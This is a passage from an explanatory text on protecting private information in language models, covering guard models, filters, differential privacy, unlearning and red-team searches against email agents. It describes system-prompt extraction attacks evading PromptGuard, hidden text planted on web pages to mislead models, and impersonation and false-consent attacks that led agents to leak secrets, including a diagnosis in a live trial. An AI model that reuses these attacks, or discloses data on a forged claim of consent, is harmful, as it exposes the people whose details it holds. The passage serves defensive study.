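A guard model classifies a whole request or reply, so it can flag a request that contains no personal information yet. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a category for the unauthorised disclosure of details such as addresses, medical records and passwords. It labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the developer decides whether to block the controversial ones.

Privacy is less prominent in other guard models. *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guard models, lists the four categories of Google's ShieldGemma as sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Nakka and colleagues used 14 guard models that take both the prompt and the reply as input, but list a privacy-specific output for only two. Several others, including Qwen3Guard, cover privacy within a broader safety verdict.

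A general accuracy figure can hide this weakness. The largest Qwen3Guard has an average F1 of 90.0 out of 100 on seven English tests of harmful prompts, but these tests cover many kinds of harm. Qwen Team also chose whether to block or allow controversial prompts separately for each test, using whichever setting scored higher. Blocking them raised the score on one test from 76.0 to 91.4 and lowered it on another from 82.8 to 68.9, so a developer who has to choose one setting should expect a lower average.

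In the privacy category of *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test in Arabic, Qwen3Guard caught 91.8% of 49 unsafe replies, Llama Guard 4 caught 12.2% and PolyGuard caught 8.2%. Llama Guard 4 still classified 60.0% of all replies in the category correctly, because most of them were safe. A guard that passed every reply would have scored 59.2%. The sample is small and in one language, but the gap between Qwen3Guard and the other two is too large to be due to chance.

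### The attacks that PromptGuard missed

A guard can also check for signs of an attack instead of a harmful subject. PromptGuard, a small model from Meta, checks only the prompt and is designed to detect jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Nie and colleagues placed it in front of two models whose system prompts they were trying to extract. The scores are again average similarities between the system prompt and the closest reply.

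| Attack method | Llama 3.1 8B, no filter | With PromptGuard | GPT-4o, no filter | With PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak | 0.084 | 0.084 | not applicable | not applicable |
| PromptFuzz | 0.252 | 0.000 | 0.655 | 0.408 |
| ReAct-Leak | 0.615 | 0.000 | 0.599 | 0.000 |
| PrivAgent | 0.718 | 0.589 | 0.745 | 0.745 |

On Llama, PromptGuard completely stopped PromptFuzz and ReAct-Leak, and PLeak had hardly worked even without the filter. But most of PrivAgent's newly generated prompts evidently got through, and on GPT-4o the filter made no difference to them. Nie and colleagues found the same pattern when they attacked 12 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store. PromptGuard reduced ReAct-Leak's success rate from 91% to zero, while PrivAgent succeeded on all 12 with or without the filter. The researchers did not know the applications' real system prompts, so they had to judge success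 by reading the replies.

Nie and colleagues suspect that PromptGuard's training data consisted mainly of harmful content and had no examples of privacy leaks. They also think PromptGuard had probably seen the well-known prompts that some older methods start from. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either. PrivAgent generated its prompts against unprotected models, so the attacks that got past PromptGuard weren't designed to evade it. An adaptive attack might have done even better.

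Filtering replies would have been easier here. The developer knows the system prompt, so a program can compare each reply with it and block a close match, however strange the request was. This also works for a planted or stored phone number, but not for information that the developer doesn't know the model has.

### Using red-team records to improve a filter

PromptGuard's failure suggests that developers should add new attacks to a filter's training data soon after finding them. When a prompt gets past the swimming pool's filter, the engineers can save it with the correct label and generate variations of it. As with refusal training, they should leave some attack methods out of the training data and use them for testing.

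The filter also needs examples of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Qwen Team paired a prompt about making a bomb with one about making a cake, for example, so that the guard would not treat the word "make" as a warning sign. The pool's engineers could pair a stranger's request for Ilse's number with a request for the pool's own number. A harder pair is the same question asked by a stranger and by Ilse, who wants to check that the pool has her current number. No filter can separate those two from the words alone, so the engineers have to include in its input whether the user has logged in, and as whom.

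The balance of safe and harmful training examples also affects how much a filter blocks. Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples made the guard more permissive about borderline cases, so adding thousands of new attacks without new harmless requests could make a filter block much more. Qwen Team used this effect to train a strict and a permissive version, then labelled the texts on which they disagreed as controversial. The pool's engineers could send such cases to a person.

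Regular retraining can require little labelled data. Uppala fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, to detect personal information. The fine-tuned model outperformed Privacy Filter on the AI4Privacy texts after 500 labelled examples, and on French, German and Spanish support messages after 100. However, the training and test examples came from the same datasets, so the results show how quickly a detector adapts to familiar text but don't measure its resistance to new attacks.

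### Copies, near-copies and silence

A developer can protect memorised information by blocking replies that copy the training data. For example, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has a setting that blocks suggestions if about 150 characters match public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a stricter filter, called MemFree, in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Before the model adds each word or part of a word, MemFree checks whether it would complete a short sequence from the training data and, if so, makes the model choose another.

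Searching the whole training set at every step would take too long, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a stored sequence but sometimes reports one that isn't there. The index for 800 gigabytes of training text took up only 1.6 gigabytes.

MemFree blocked every exact copy of the sequences in its index, but the models still produced training text with changed punctuation, a misspelled word or a synonym. To a human reader, the result looked nearly identical to the original. Ordinary requests for a different style also got memorised code past Copilot's filter. Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many memorised passages in unfiltered output when they counted close matches as well as exact ones. They caution that their similarity measure is rough and may overcount or undercount these passages.

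Exact matching is even less suited to personal facts, which may be easy to paraphrase or too short to trigger the filter. The small index left out sequences that occurred only once, so it would not protect a number that appeared on a single page. Storing every ten-piece sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

A filter that blocks only text from the training data can itself leak information, because users can learn from each block that a particular passage was in that data. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, used this to work out when Copilot's training data ended. They also recovered private cryptographic keys from another model's training data, and their method can work even if the model has not memorised the keys. Removing the filter would allow the model to output exact copies of its training text again, so developers have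 to weigh that risk against the information the filter leaks.

ChatGPT's list of blocked names drew attention to the people on it, and training a model to refuse by name can do the same. Users compared error messages, soon identified several of the names, and began to speculate about why each person was listed. It helps to use the same wording for blocked replies and ordinary refusals, so that outsiders can't tell them apart.

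Some filters compare requests from different users to detect a coordinated attack. Debenedetti and colleagues show that this can create a new privacy problem, because an attacker can use such a filter to find out what other users have asked.

### When violating requests are rare

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 1,000 of which violate privacy. A filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

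- Violating requests flagged: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- Harmless requests flagged: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- Total flagged: 950 + 9,990 = 10,940
- Share of flagged requests that are violating: 950 / 10,940 = 8.7%

The filter classifies about 99% of requests correctly, but more than nine in ten of the requests it flags are harmless. If the chatbot blocks every flagged request, it turns away about ten ordinary users for each violating request it stops.

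Test sets can hide this problem because so many of their examples contain personal information. In the Russian test set in *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which describes a combined safety and privacy filter, 79% of the examples do. If 79% of requests were violations, 99.7% of the imaginary filter's flags would be correct.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is also realistic, or even optimistic. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that Llama-Guard-3-1B and ShieldGemma-2B blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions, but Llama-Guard-3-1B also blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones and ShieldGemma-2B blocked 1.3%. If the guards had those false-alarm rates on the million requests above and caught 98% of the violating ones, only 1.5% of the requests flagged by Llama-Guard-3-1B would be violating, and 7.0% of those flagged by ShieldGemma-2B. The medical test did not measure privacy, where the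 guards could do better or worse.

Most filters score each text and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more violations. The developer can instead keep the threshold low and send only the flagged requests to a slower, more careful check. The table compares these choices, using invented but plausible rates for the higher threshold and the second check.

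| Design | Violating requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Stricter threshold: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44.5% |
| First filter, then a check that catches 95% and wrongly flags 5% of what it receives | about 903 | about 500 | 64.4% |

The second check does better than the stricter threshold on both counts, and it processes only 10,940 requests. Nakka and colleagues' investigating agent cost 2.6 cents per case. At that rate, checking those requests would cost about $290, compared with $26,200 for the full million. Hsu and Berlin intend their detector to serve as this kind of fast first stage before more expensive checks. The detector processed about 60 texts a second, while Privacy Filter processed six on the same hardware.

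The calculation assumes that the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first filter's. If both models treat every mention of a phone number as suspicious, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms. The second check works better with different information, such as the user's login status, the retrieved pages or the draft reply.

A second check cannot recover the 50 violating requests that the first filter missed. An attacker can also keep rewording a request until one version gets past the filter. The model may still refuse a request that gets through, and the filter on replies may still catch the address. Most flags are false alarms, so one flag is weak evidence against a user, but the developer can limit an account after repeated flags.

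## Removing or shielding the information before anyone asks

Refusal training and filters do not remove private information, so a request that gets past both can still extract it. Developers can instead remove the information from the training data, limit how much a model learns from any single text, or edit the trained model. People can also make their own web pages harder for a model to collect personal information from.

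### Cleaning the training data

To scrub training data, a developer runs a detector of personal information over every document, then deletes each item the detector marks or replaces it with a placeholder. The treasurer's phone number on the choir's page would become the word PHONE, and the model could still learn from the rest of the page. People can then check a sample, correct the detector and run it again.

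Whatever the detector misses stays in the data. OpenAI's tests of Privacy Filter showed that unusual formats and missing context cause many misses. Training data is so large that even a low error rate matters. A detector that finds 99% of a billion pieces of personal information would leave ten million behind. Some models also need personal details to do their work, and *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) gives health care as an example.

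Deduplication removes repeated text, whether or not it is private. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models produced a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Each repetition adjusts the parameters towards the same words, which makes repeated text easier to memorise, but the researchers left open why ten copies have a thousandfold effect.

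They also compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, and the other on a version of C4 without exact repeats of 50 or more tokens (words or pieces of words). In a million samples from each, the second model produced about 20 times less training text. But a phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so although deduplication can reduce forty copies of the choir's whole page to one, it leaves the number in forty concert programmes that each give it in their own words.

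A language model can learn to reproduce an email address that appears only once in its fine-tuning data. Borkar and colleagues inserted email addresses once each into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on it. The model could not reproduce some addresses soon after seeing them, but could after further training on similar text. When the researchers removed the later text that shared names with 177 of these addresses and repeated the training, the model reproduced only ten of them.

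Red teaming can help clean training data. Perez and colleagues proposed that developers trace a leaked string to its source and delete that source before training the next model. The developer then has to test the new model for leaks of other people's details too, because Borkar and colleagues found that removing some people's information can lead a model to memorise someone else's.

### A limit on what one text can teach

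Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to find the personal information. It limits how much any one text can change the trained model. A training procedure M is differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

D is the training data, and D′ is the same data without one protected unit, such as a page. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would give the treasurer's number when asked. The inequality must hold for every choice of D, D′ and S, and also with D and D′ swapped. A small ε (epsilon) keeps the two probabilities close, and δ (delta) allows a tiny extra difference between them.

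Suppose ε is 2, so e^ε is about 7.4, and δ is small enough to ignore. If a model trained without the choir's page had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the number, training on the page could raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million. The limit applies to the model itself, so it holds for every prompt, including those no red team has thought of. It is much weaker for facts that are easy to guess. If the chance without the page were 10%, training on the page could raise it to as much as 74%.

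Developers usually achieve this by adding noise during training:

1. The software picks a batch of texts at random.
2. For each text, it calculates how that text alone would adjust the parameters, and shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a fixed limit.
3. It adds the adjustments together with random noise, then updates the model.
4. A separate calculation keeps track of the total ε and δ over all the updates.

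The noise makes a single text's contribution hard to detect, but a pattern that occurs in thousands of texts still stands out. Large batches help because the same amount of noise then obscures common patterns less.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences, and training ran on 2,048 chips. The protected unit was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so the guarantee covers a stretch of text rather than a person. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources, and each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

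Copies weaken the protection quickly because the factor e^ε applies once per copy. The table continues the choir page example and assumes that each copy fits into one sequence.

| Copies of the page | Largest possible factor | Limit on the chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 55 | 55 in a million |
| 4 | 2,981 | 0.3% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | none |

With seven copies, the formula allows a probability above 1, so the guarantee no longer rules out a leak, though the model may not leak the number. Deduplication therefore makes differential privacy more useful. A developer could also protect everything about one person as a single unit, but would have to know whom each of the billions of texts is about.

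Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation with about a million samples of its training data. It gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and compared the continuation with the sample's next 50. VaultGemma produced no exact or near copies, whereas every Gemma model in the comparison that was trained without differential privacy produced some. The test looked for copied passages, so it would not have caught a memorised phone number in a new sentence.

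Red teaming can also check whether the noise works as intended. Engineers could invent many records, toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data, then have testers use the finished model to guess which were included. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, the testers should be right at most e² / (1 + e²), or about 88%, of the time on average. If they were right 95% of the time over many records, the code or the calculation of ε would almost certainly be wrong.

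Running the same experiment on small models with several amounts of noise would show how much noise is needed before testers do little better than chance, and how much that noise lowers quality. The testers' failure would be much weaker evidence than their success, because a better attack might still succeed.

### What the noise costs

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019. The first three rows come from Google. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), in which the models wrote encyclopedia articles and another model checked each claim against Wikipedia.

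| Test, score in per cent | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

VaultGemma is closer to the 2019 model than to Gemma 3 on most of these tests. Gemma 3 had different training data, which could account for some of the gap. But a Gemma 2 model about twice VaultGemma's size, trained on the same data, also did better on the articles, scoring 49.4% for AI and 50.3% for science.

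Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, and that the models often make false statements where they lack knowledge. These errors can also harm privacy, because a chatbot that has not learned a pharmacy's number may give out somebody else's, as Gemini did with Fernando's.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 on invented facts. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. That threshold doesn't apply to every model, since VaultGemma learned many facts with an ε of 2. Still, the result suggests that a clinic fine-tuning a model on a small set of records could find it hard to get both useful answers and a strong privacy guarantee.

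### Making a finished model forget

Unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, at far less than the cost of training it again. Many methods fine-tune the model with a loss like this:

loss = −(average loss on the data to forget) + λ × (average penalty on the data to keep)

Training lowers the total, which makes the answers the model should forget less likely. The penalty grows if the model gets worse at other things, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The first term can keep falling without limit, so too much of this training can ruin the model.

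Asking a model directly for the information is a weak test of whether unlearning has worked. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on contact details from the Enron emails and then applied 19 unlearning methods. They tested the results with direct questions, with prompts that included a few examples of other people's details, and by fine-tuning the model on 50 examples before asking. The table gives the share of details that each test recovered, along with the model's score on questions about the news as a measure of what else it lost.

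| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Gradient ascent (raising the loss on the details) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO (a gentler version of this) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% | 29.0 |
| RMU (disrupting the model's internal representations) | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |
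| Trained without the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |

Gradient ascent and NPO passed the first two tests, but most of the details came back after a little more training. RMU resisted this recovery far better, but the model lost most of its ability to answer other questions. The model in the last row is the baseline because it had never seen the emails. It still produced 13.1% of the details after fine-tuning, probably because it learned from the 50 examples how companies form their addresses. Only recovery above that level suggests that information had remained. The comparison is rough, since some models got ten passes through the examples and others three.

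Chen and colleagues gave the methods only a fifth of the details to forget, but the other details became about as hard to obtain as those. This helps a developer who can't list every private item. It could also mean that the model learned to avoid a type of answer without losing the particular facts.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for private information that remains in a model after unlearning. They trained models on the details of 400 invented people and then applied five unlearning methods. After one method, a model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but an auditor with full access to the model could still recover about 97% of the postcode characters from traces in its probabilities. The same audit gained nothing on postcodes from a model that had never seen them.

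The 97% figure is imprecise because it covers only five people's postcodes. Still, the audit also worked on other details and on a second model. The audit recovered nearly all the birth years from a model trained to refuse, which supports the earlier doubt about whether NAUF deletes anything. Ordinary chatbot users don't have this kind of access, but anyone who downloads an open model does. Customers who can fine-tune a company's model could attempt the kind of recovery Chen and colleagues tested.

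Sometimes rephrasing or translating a question is enough to bring back supposedly forgotten information, according to studies listed in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026). Newer methods are designed to close these gaps, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that its method, PARS, withstands further training and jailbreaks better than earlier ones.

### Replacing a fact with a false one

Some methods teach the model an invented detail in place of the real one. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Privacy Amnesia for Large Language Models*, find the part of a phone number or address that most helps the model predict the rest. They make the model unlearn only that part, then train it on a substitute. Against attacks that included rephrased questions, this reduced the risk score for phone numbers to zero and lowered the score for addresses by 9.8% to 87.6%. The address score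 gives partial credit for the right region or city, which a model can sometimes guess.

Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, use false information instead of unlearning. Whiteout picks one false value, such as an address that a postal database confirms doesn't exist. The model writes about ten varied sentences that state this value, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them. None of the seven models tested disclosed a protected birthday, email address or home address, and protecting up to 500 people at once barely changed scores on general tests. On GPT-4o mini, protecting and testing one detail cost about 14 cents.

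These results seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that one method of training on substitute answers doubled the leaks to direct questions, from 14.5% to 30.7%. Whiteout's single, consistent false value may work better than random ones. Whiteout's test of further training was also easier to pass, because the attacker retrained the model on the details of four other protected people, whereas Chen and colleagues used 50 examples. Running both tests on the same models would show which difference matters.

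Whiteout also makes the model give false answers about real people, usually the exact ones the developer chose. Ha and colleagues warn that others could use the technique to plant lies, so a developer would have to check who is asking for a change and whether the detail is about them.

### A competition to protect a leaking model

For the NeurIPS 2024 LLM Privacy Challenge, the organisers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on invented conversations full of personal details. Defenders had to keep the model from revealing these details without making it less useful. They could see scrubbed and original versions of some conversations, but not those reserved for the final test.

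*MEL-PETs Defense for the NeurIPS 2024 LLM Privacy Challenge Blue Team Track* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry from a Mitsubishi Electric team. The team fine-tuned the model further on the scrubbed conversations so that it would write placeholders instead of names. They then added a system prompt warning against the kind of request used in the organisers' sample attack.

| Details the attack recovered | No defence | Further training | Training and system prompt |
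|---|---|---|---|
| Names (of 11,984) | 101 | 41 | 3 |
| Locations (of 6,286) | 272 | 154 | 8 |
| Dates (of 1,024) | 375 | 374 | 1 |
| Phone numbers (of 6) | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| All types (of 19,337) | 756 (3.91%) | 577 (2.98%) | 12 (0.06%) |

The further training more than halved leaks of names but barely changed leaks of dates. Most of the improvement came from the system prompt, which removes no information from the model. The team wrote that prompt with the sample attack in mind and measured both steps on the conversations it could see, so the 0.06% rate is weak evidence of how well they would work against a different attack. The team notes that a jailbreak might get around the prompt.

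The competition's data also illustrates the limits of scrubbing. In the team's example, a placeholder for a location had replaced the words "local farmers".

### Shielding a personal page

People have long disguised email addresses on their web pages, for instance by writing "at" instead of "@". *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) tested whether this stops language models from collecting the addresses. The researchers ran ten models from about 2023 on 100 invented profiles, 300 real profiles of celebrities, physicians and professors, and 127 court cases. About a third of the professors had spelled out the symbols in their email addresses, and GPT-4 still extracted 97% of those addresses.

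The researchers then added text to the invented profiles. Human visitors can't see this text, but it steers a model towards false details. The table shows how many email addresses each method extracted correctly.

| Method of extraction | No defence | Symbols spelled out | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro | 98% | 96% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96% | 94% | 5% |
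| Flan-UL2 | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| Simple search pattern | 100% | 0% | 99% |

A search pattern doesn't follow instructions, so the hidden text had almost no effect on it. When the researchers also replaced the names in the addresses with descriptions such as "first name", every method failed. They also tried adaptive attacks that used defenses against planted instructions. One attack recovered 22% of the addresses but cut the success rate on unprotected profiles from 93% to 48%.

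The shield works only while models follow instructions hidden in a web page. Developers are trying to stop this, because the same weakness let an attacker use a support ticket to steal a company's records. If they succeeded, profiles would be easier to harvest. The false details could also mislead a legitimate visitor whose assistant reads the page for them. If a detail doesn't need to be public, taking it off the page is safer than hiding it from models.

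### Information that stays within reach

These methods don't protect information that a model finds by web search, infers from clues or reads in its context. Ha and colleagues assume that a protected detail has already disappeared from the web and from public records. Many people's details are still there, and those people can't put misleading text on a data broker's site.

Developers can limit the private information the model reads. The pool's engineers, for example, can give the assistant a lesson list without the phone numbers it never uses. The assistant still has to decide who should get the details it does need.

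## Improving an agent's privacy instructions against simulated attackers

An agent that answers a swimming pool's email has to tell instructors about swimmers' health, parents about lesson times and the accountant about unpaid bills, so it can't refuse everyone, as a chatbot can when asked for a private person's phone number. It has to keep deciding correctly who may have which detail through a long exchange, because someone it refuses can write again with a different story.

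The quickest way to guide such an agent is to improve its written instructions, which requires no training. Even a general reminder about privacy can help. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents talk about everyday tasks, such as negotiating with a landlord, with no attacker present. Each agent held about 147 details about an invented person. Without a privacy instruction, the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking disclosed about 1.6% of the details it should have withheld in a one-turn conversation, and 4.9% over six turns. Telling it to consider who would receive each detail, and for what task, reduced the six-turn figure to 2.8%. The same instruction made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 8B, which disclosed about 0.8% with or without it but also shared the least of the information its tasks required.

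### Turning a privacy rule into a simulation

Zhang and Yang tested agents against simulated attackers and used the results to rewrite the agents' instructions. Each test starts from a privacy norm, such as that a lawyer should not email details of a client's alleged crime to a pen pal. A language model turns the norm into a scenario by inventing the people, their relationships and a few secrets, and the researchers then edit the scenario. Three agents play the data subject (the client), the sender (the lawyer) and the recipient (the pen pal). They communicate through mock versions of Gmail, Facebook, Messenger and Notion.

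1. The client's agent sends the secrets to the lawyer's agent, then stops taking part.
2. The pen pal's agent contacts the lawyer's agent and tries to obtain the secrets.
3. These two agents take turns until the pen pal's agent ends its task or the simulation reaches a limit on time or actions.
4. Another model checks each action by the lawyer's agent for any of the secrets.

Zhang and Yang first ran 100 scenarios ten times each, with GPT-4.1 mini playing every role. The sender's instructions already asked for the highest privacy standards, but the average leak velocity, which gives more weight to early leaks, was 31.2%. It fell to 16.5% when the larger GPT-4.1 played the sender, but rose only to 33.0% when GPT-4.1 played the attacker instead. Because a more capable attacker made so little difference, finding the serious weaknesses would take better attack instructions.

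### Searching for attacks and defences in turn

Zhang and Yang had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write those instructions, without changing the agents' parameters. This model, the optimiser, first reads earlier conversations and their scores, analyses why some attacks failed and others succeeded, and rewrites the attacker's instructions while the defender's stay fixed. It then reads the worst leaks and rewrites the defender's instructions while the attacks stay fixed.

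The attack search runs separately for each scenario, because a story that persuades a lawyer may be useless against a book editor. Good attacks are also rare. Most new ones extract no private information and score zero, so the scores don't show which of them came closer. The search therefore runs 30 parallel threads, each developing its own attack.

At every step, the software tries each thread's attack once and picks the best. One success may be luck, so it runs that attack ten more times. If the attack does better than all earlier ones, every thread receives the step's most successful conversations to build on. Sharing conversations at every step worked less well, because all the threads then tried the same idea. Ten steps take 400 simulations per scenario, or 2,000 for the five scenarios Zhang and Yang used for the search.

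Progress was uneven. In one scenario, the best attack's leak velocity rose from 0.07 to 0.56 in three steps, fell to 0.31 by the fifth, and reached 0.96 in the eighth. Stopping the search at the fifth step would have understated the agent's vulnerability.

The defence search needs only one thread because it looks for a single instruction that works in all five scenarios, and every leak reveals a weakness that the optimiser can try to fix. Each of the ten steps uses 30 simulations, six per scenario.

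### From 3.4% to 76%, and back

Zhang and Yang chose five scenarios in which the agent leaked very little under the basic instructions. After each search, they ran every scenario 20 more times to check that the result was not due to luck.

| Stage | What changed | Average leak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Basic instructions on both sides | 3.4% |
| First attack search | Attackers make false claims of consent | 76.0% |
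| First defence search | The sender must get consent from the data subject | 2.5% |
| Second attack search | Attackers impersonate the data subject | 42.2% |
| Second defence search | The sender verifies identity at each step | 7.1% |

The first improved defence required consent but did not make sure who had given it. The final one turns the decision into a fixed procedure:

1. When a request arrives, check which account it came from.
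2. If the request is genuine, ask the data subject for consent in a separate message.
3. While waiting, share nothing, whatever else the requester writes.
4. Accept an answer only from the data subject's own account, then share or refuse accordingly.

Zhang and Yang could not find a third set of attacks that raised the leak velocity above 7.1%. When they repeated the second round from the same starting point, the search again found impersonation attacks and a similar defence, which scored 6.6%. This suggests that the result was not due to one lucky run, although both searches used the same models and scenarios.

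The researchers also had a language model write a thorough defence without any search. It told the agent to verify the requester's identity and need for the information, and to decline inappropriate requests. Against the basic attacks, the agent's leak velocity was only 1.4%, but a new attack search aimed at this defence raised it to 46.3%. The defence correctly called for identity checks but did not specify how to do them.

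### The cost to helpfulness

The final defence at first made the agent much less helpful. When the recipient only wanted to chat, the share of the agent's actions that were helpful fell from 93.4% under the basic instructions to 31.2% under the final defence. Zhang and Yang then added one sentence telling the agent to deal helpfully with messages unrelated to sensitive information. This raised the share to 96.2% without weakening the protection, with a leak velocity of 5.2% under attack.

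Small talk is an easy test, though, because sharing a secret is always wrong in it. The data subject's agent stops taking part before the attack begins, so nobody ever gives genuine consent. The results therefore don't show whether the defence lets the right people have the information they need.

At the pool, the procedure would make the assistant write to Ilse Varga and wait for her reply before telling her instructor about her asthma, even if she was already in the water. The engineers could add a standing permission for instructors on duty. They should also include harmless requests that resemble the attacks in the search, such as the instructor's question about inhalers, and give the assistant credit for answering them. Otherwise the optimiser could drop the permission without lowering the score. One fixed instruction still can't cover every situation, which is a reason to train a separate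 model on the failures, as Wen and colleagues do.

### New scenarios, other models and a real mailbox

A defence written for five scenarios might fail in others, so Zhang and Yang tested it on the 100 scenarios from their first test, with the attacks adapted to each one by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leak velocity was 31.2% at first, rose to 49.4% with false claims of consent, and fell to 6.5% with the first improved defence. The strongest impersonation attacks raised it to 32.4%, and the final defence reduced it to 4.9%. This is good evidence that the defence works beyond its training examples. However, the attacks were adapted from the five training scenarios, and a full search in each of the 100 might have found stronger ones.

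The defence worked better with some models than with others. The table shows the leak velocity in the five training scenarios when different models played the sender against the impersonation attacks.

| Model playing the sender | Consent check only | Final defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (used in the search) | 42.2% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 17.1% | 16.1% |
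| gpt-oss-20B | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.4% | 11.6% |

The final defence hardly helped the last three models. Zhang and Yang think weaker models can't follow such a detailed procedure reliably. More reasoning did not solve the problem either. With only the consent check, gpt-oss-20B leaked more when it reasoned at length (25.2%) than when it reasoned briefly (11.7%), because models' reasoning often started from the false conclusion that they had consent. Newer models follow long instructions better, but a developer who switches to a cheaper model should still repeat the tests.

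The first column also shows that the attacks worked best on the model they were developed against. GPT-4.1 nano leaked less than half as much as GPT-4.1 mini, although it is generally the weaker model. The search had partly tailored the attacks to one model, so low figures for the others may reflect poorly fitted attacks as much as good defences.

Zhang and Yang also tried the impersonation attack outside the simulation. The defender was GPT-5.1, working through OpenAI's Atlas browser with a live Outlook account, and the secret was a mental-health diagnosis. The attack succeeded in three of five trials. In the other two, the agent flagged the supposed consent as suspicious. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, but the successes show that the weakness was not limited to the mock applications or to GPT-4.1 mini.

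### Questions that build on earlier answers

Attackers get much of their advantage from reacting to an agent's replies. Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025), in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, measured this by giving an agent a task, a person's records and a list of what it may disclose. In one scenario, a hospital's agent answers an insurer's questions about a claim and may disclose the patient's current conditions but not the family's medical history. In the other, an agent arranges a job interview and may share only the free times in a calendar.

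One part of the attacking agent reviews the conversation and chooses what to try next, and the other writes the message. Das and colleagues tested one version that works through a list of intermediate goals and another that plans only its next move. A separate model, the auditor, has access to the secret and checks after every turn whether it has been revealed. Each conversation can last up to 100 turns.

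For comparison, they used an earlier attack that asks unconnected questions. They gave it as many attempts as the other methods had turns, so its only disadvantage was that it couldn't learn from the replies. They also adapted an earlier attack that holds a conversation. The table shows the share of 20 invented people whose secret each method obtained.

| Attack | Family medical history | Confidential meetings | Other job interviews |
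|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Earlier conversational attack | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| The two new attacks | 65% and 75% | 35% and 45% | 55% and 55% |

An engineer who tested the scheduling agent with single questions would have concluded that it was safe. But the comparison slightly favours the new attacks, because Das and colleagues chose the agent's safety instructions for their strong performance against single questions. A careful developer might make the same choice. Like the defence that Zhang and Yang's model wrote without a search, the instructions performed well against the attacks at hand but failed against attacks that adapted.

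The agent sometimes revealed a secret without stating it. In one conversation, the hospital's agent mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker correctly inferred depression. To separate such inferences from wild guesses, the attacker repeated each prediction 20 times, leaving out a different part of the conversation each time. A leak counted only if at least 90% of the predictions agreed and the answer was right. By this standard, one attacker obtained the mental-health condition of 70% of the patients. It also guessed conditions for patients who had none, so a real attacker could not have trusted every answer.

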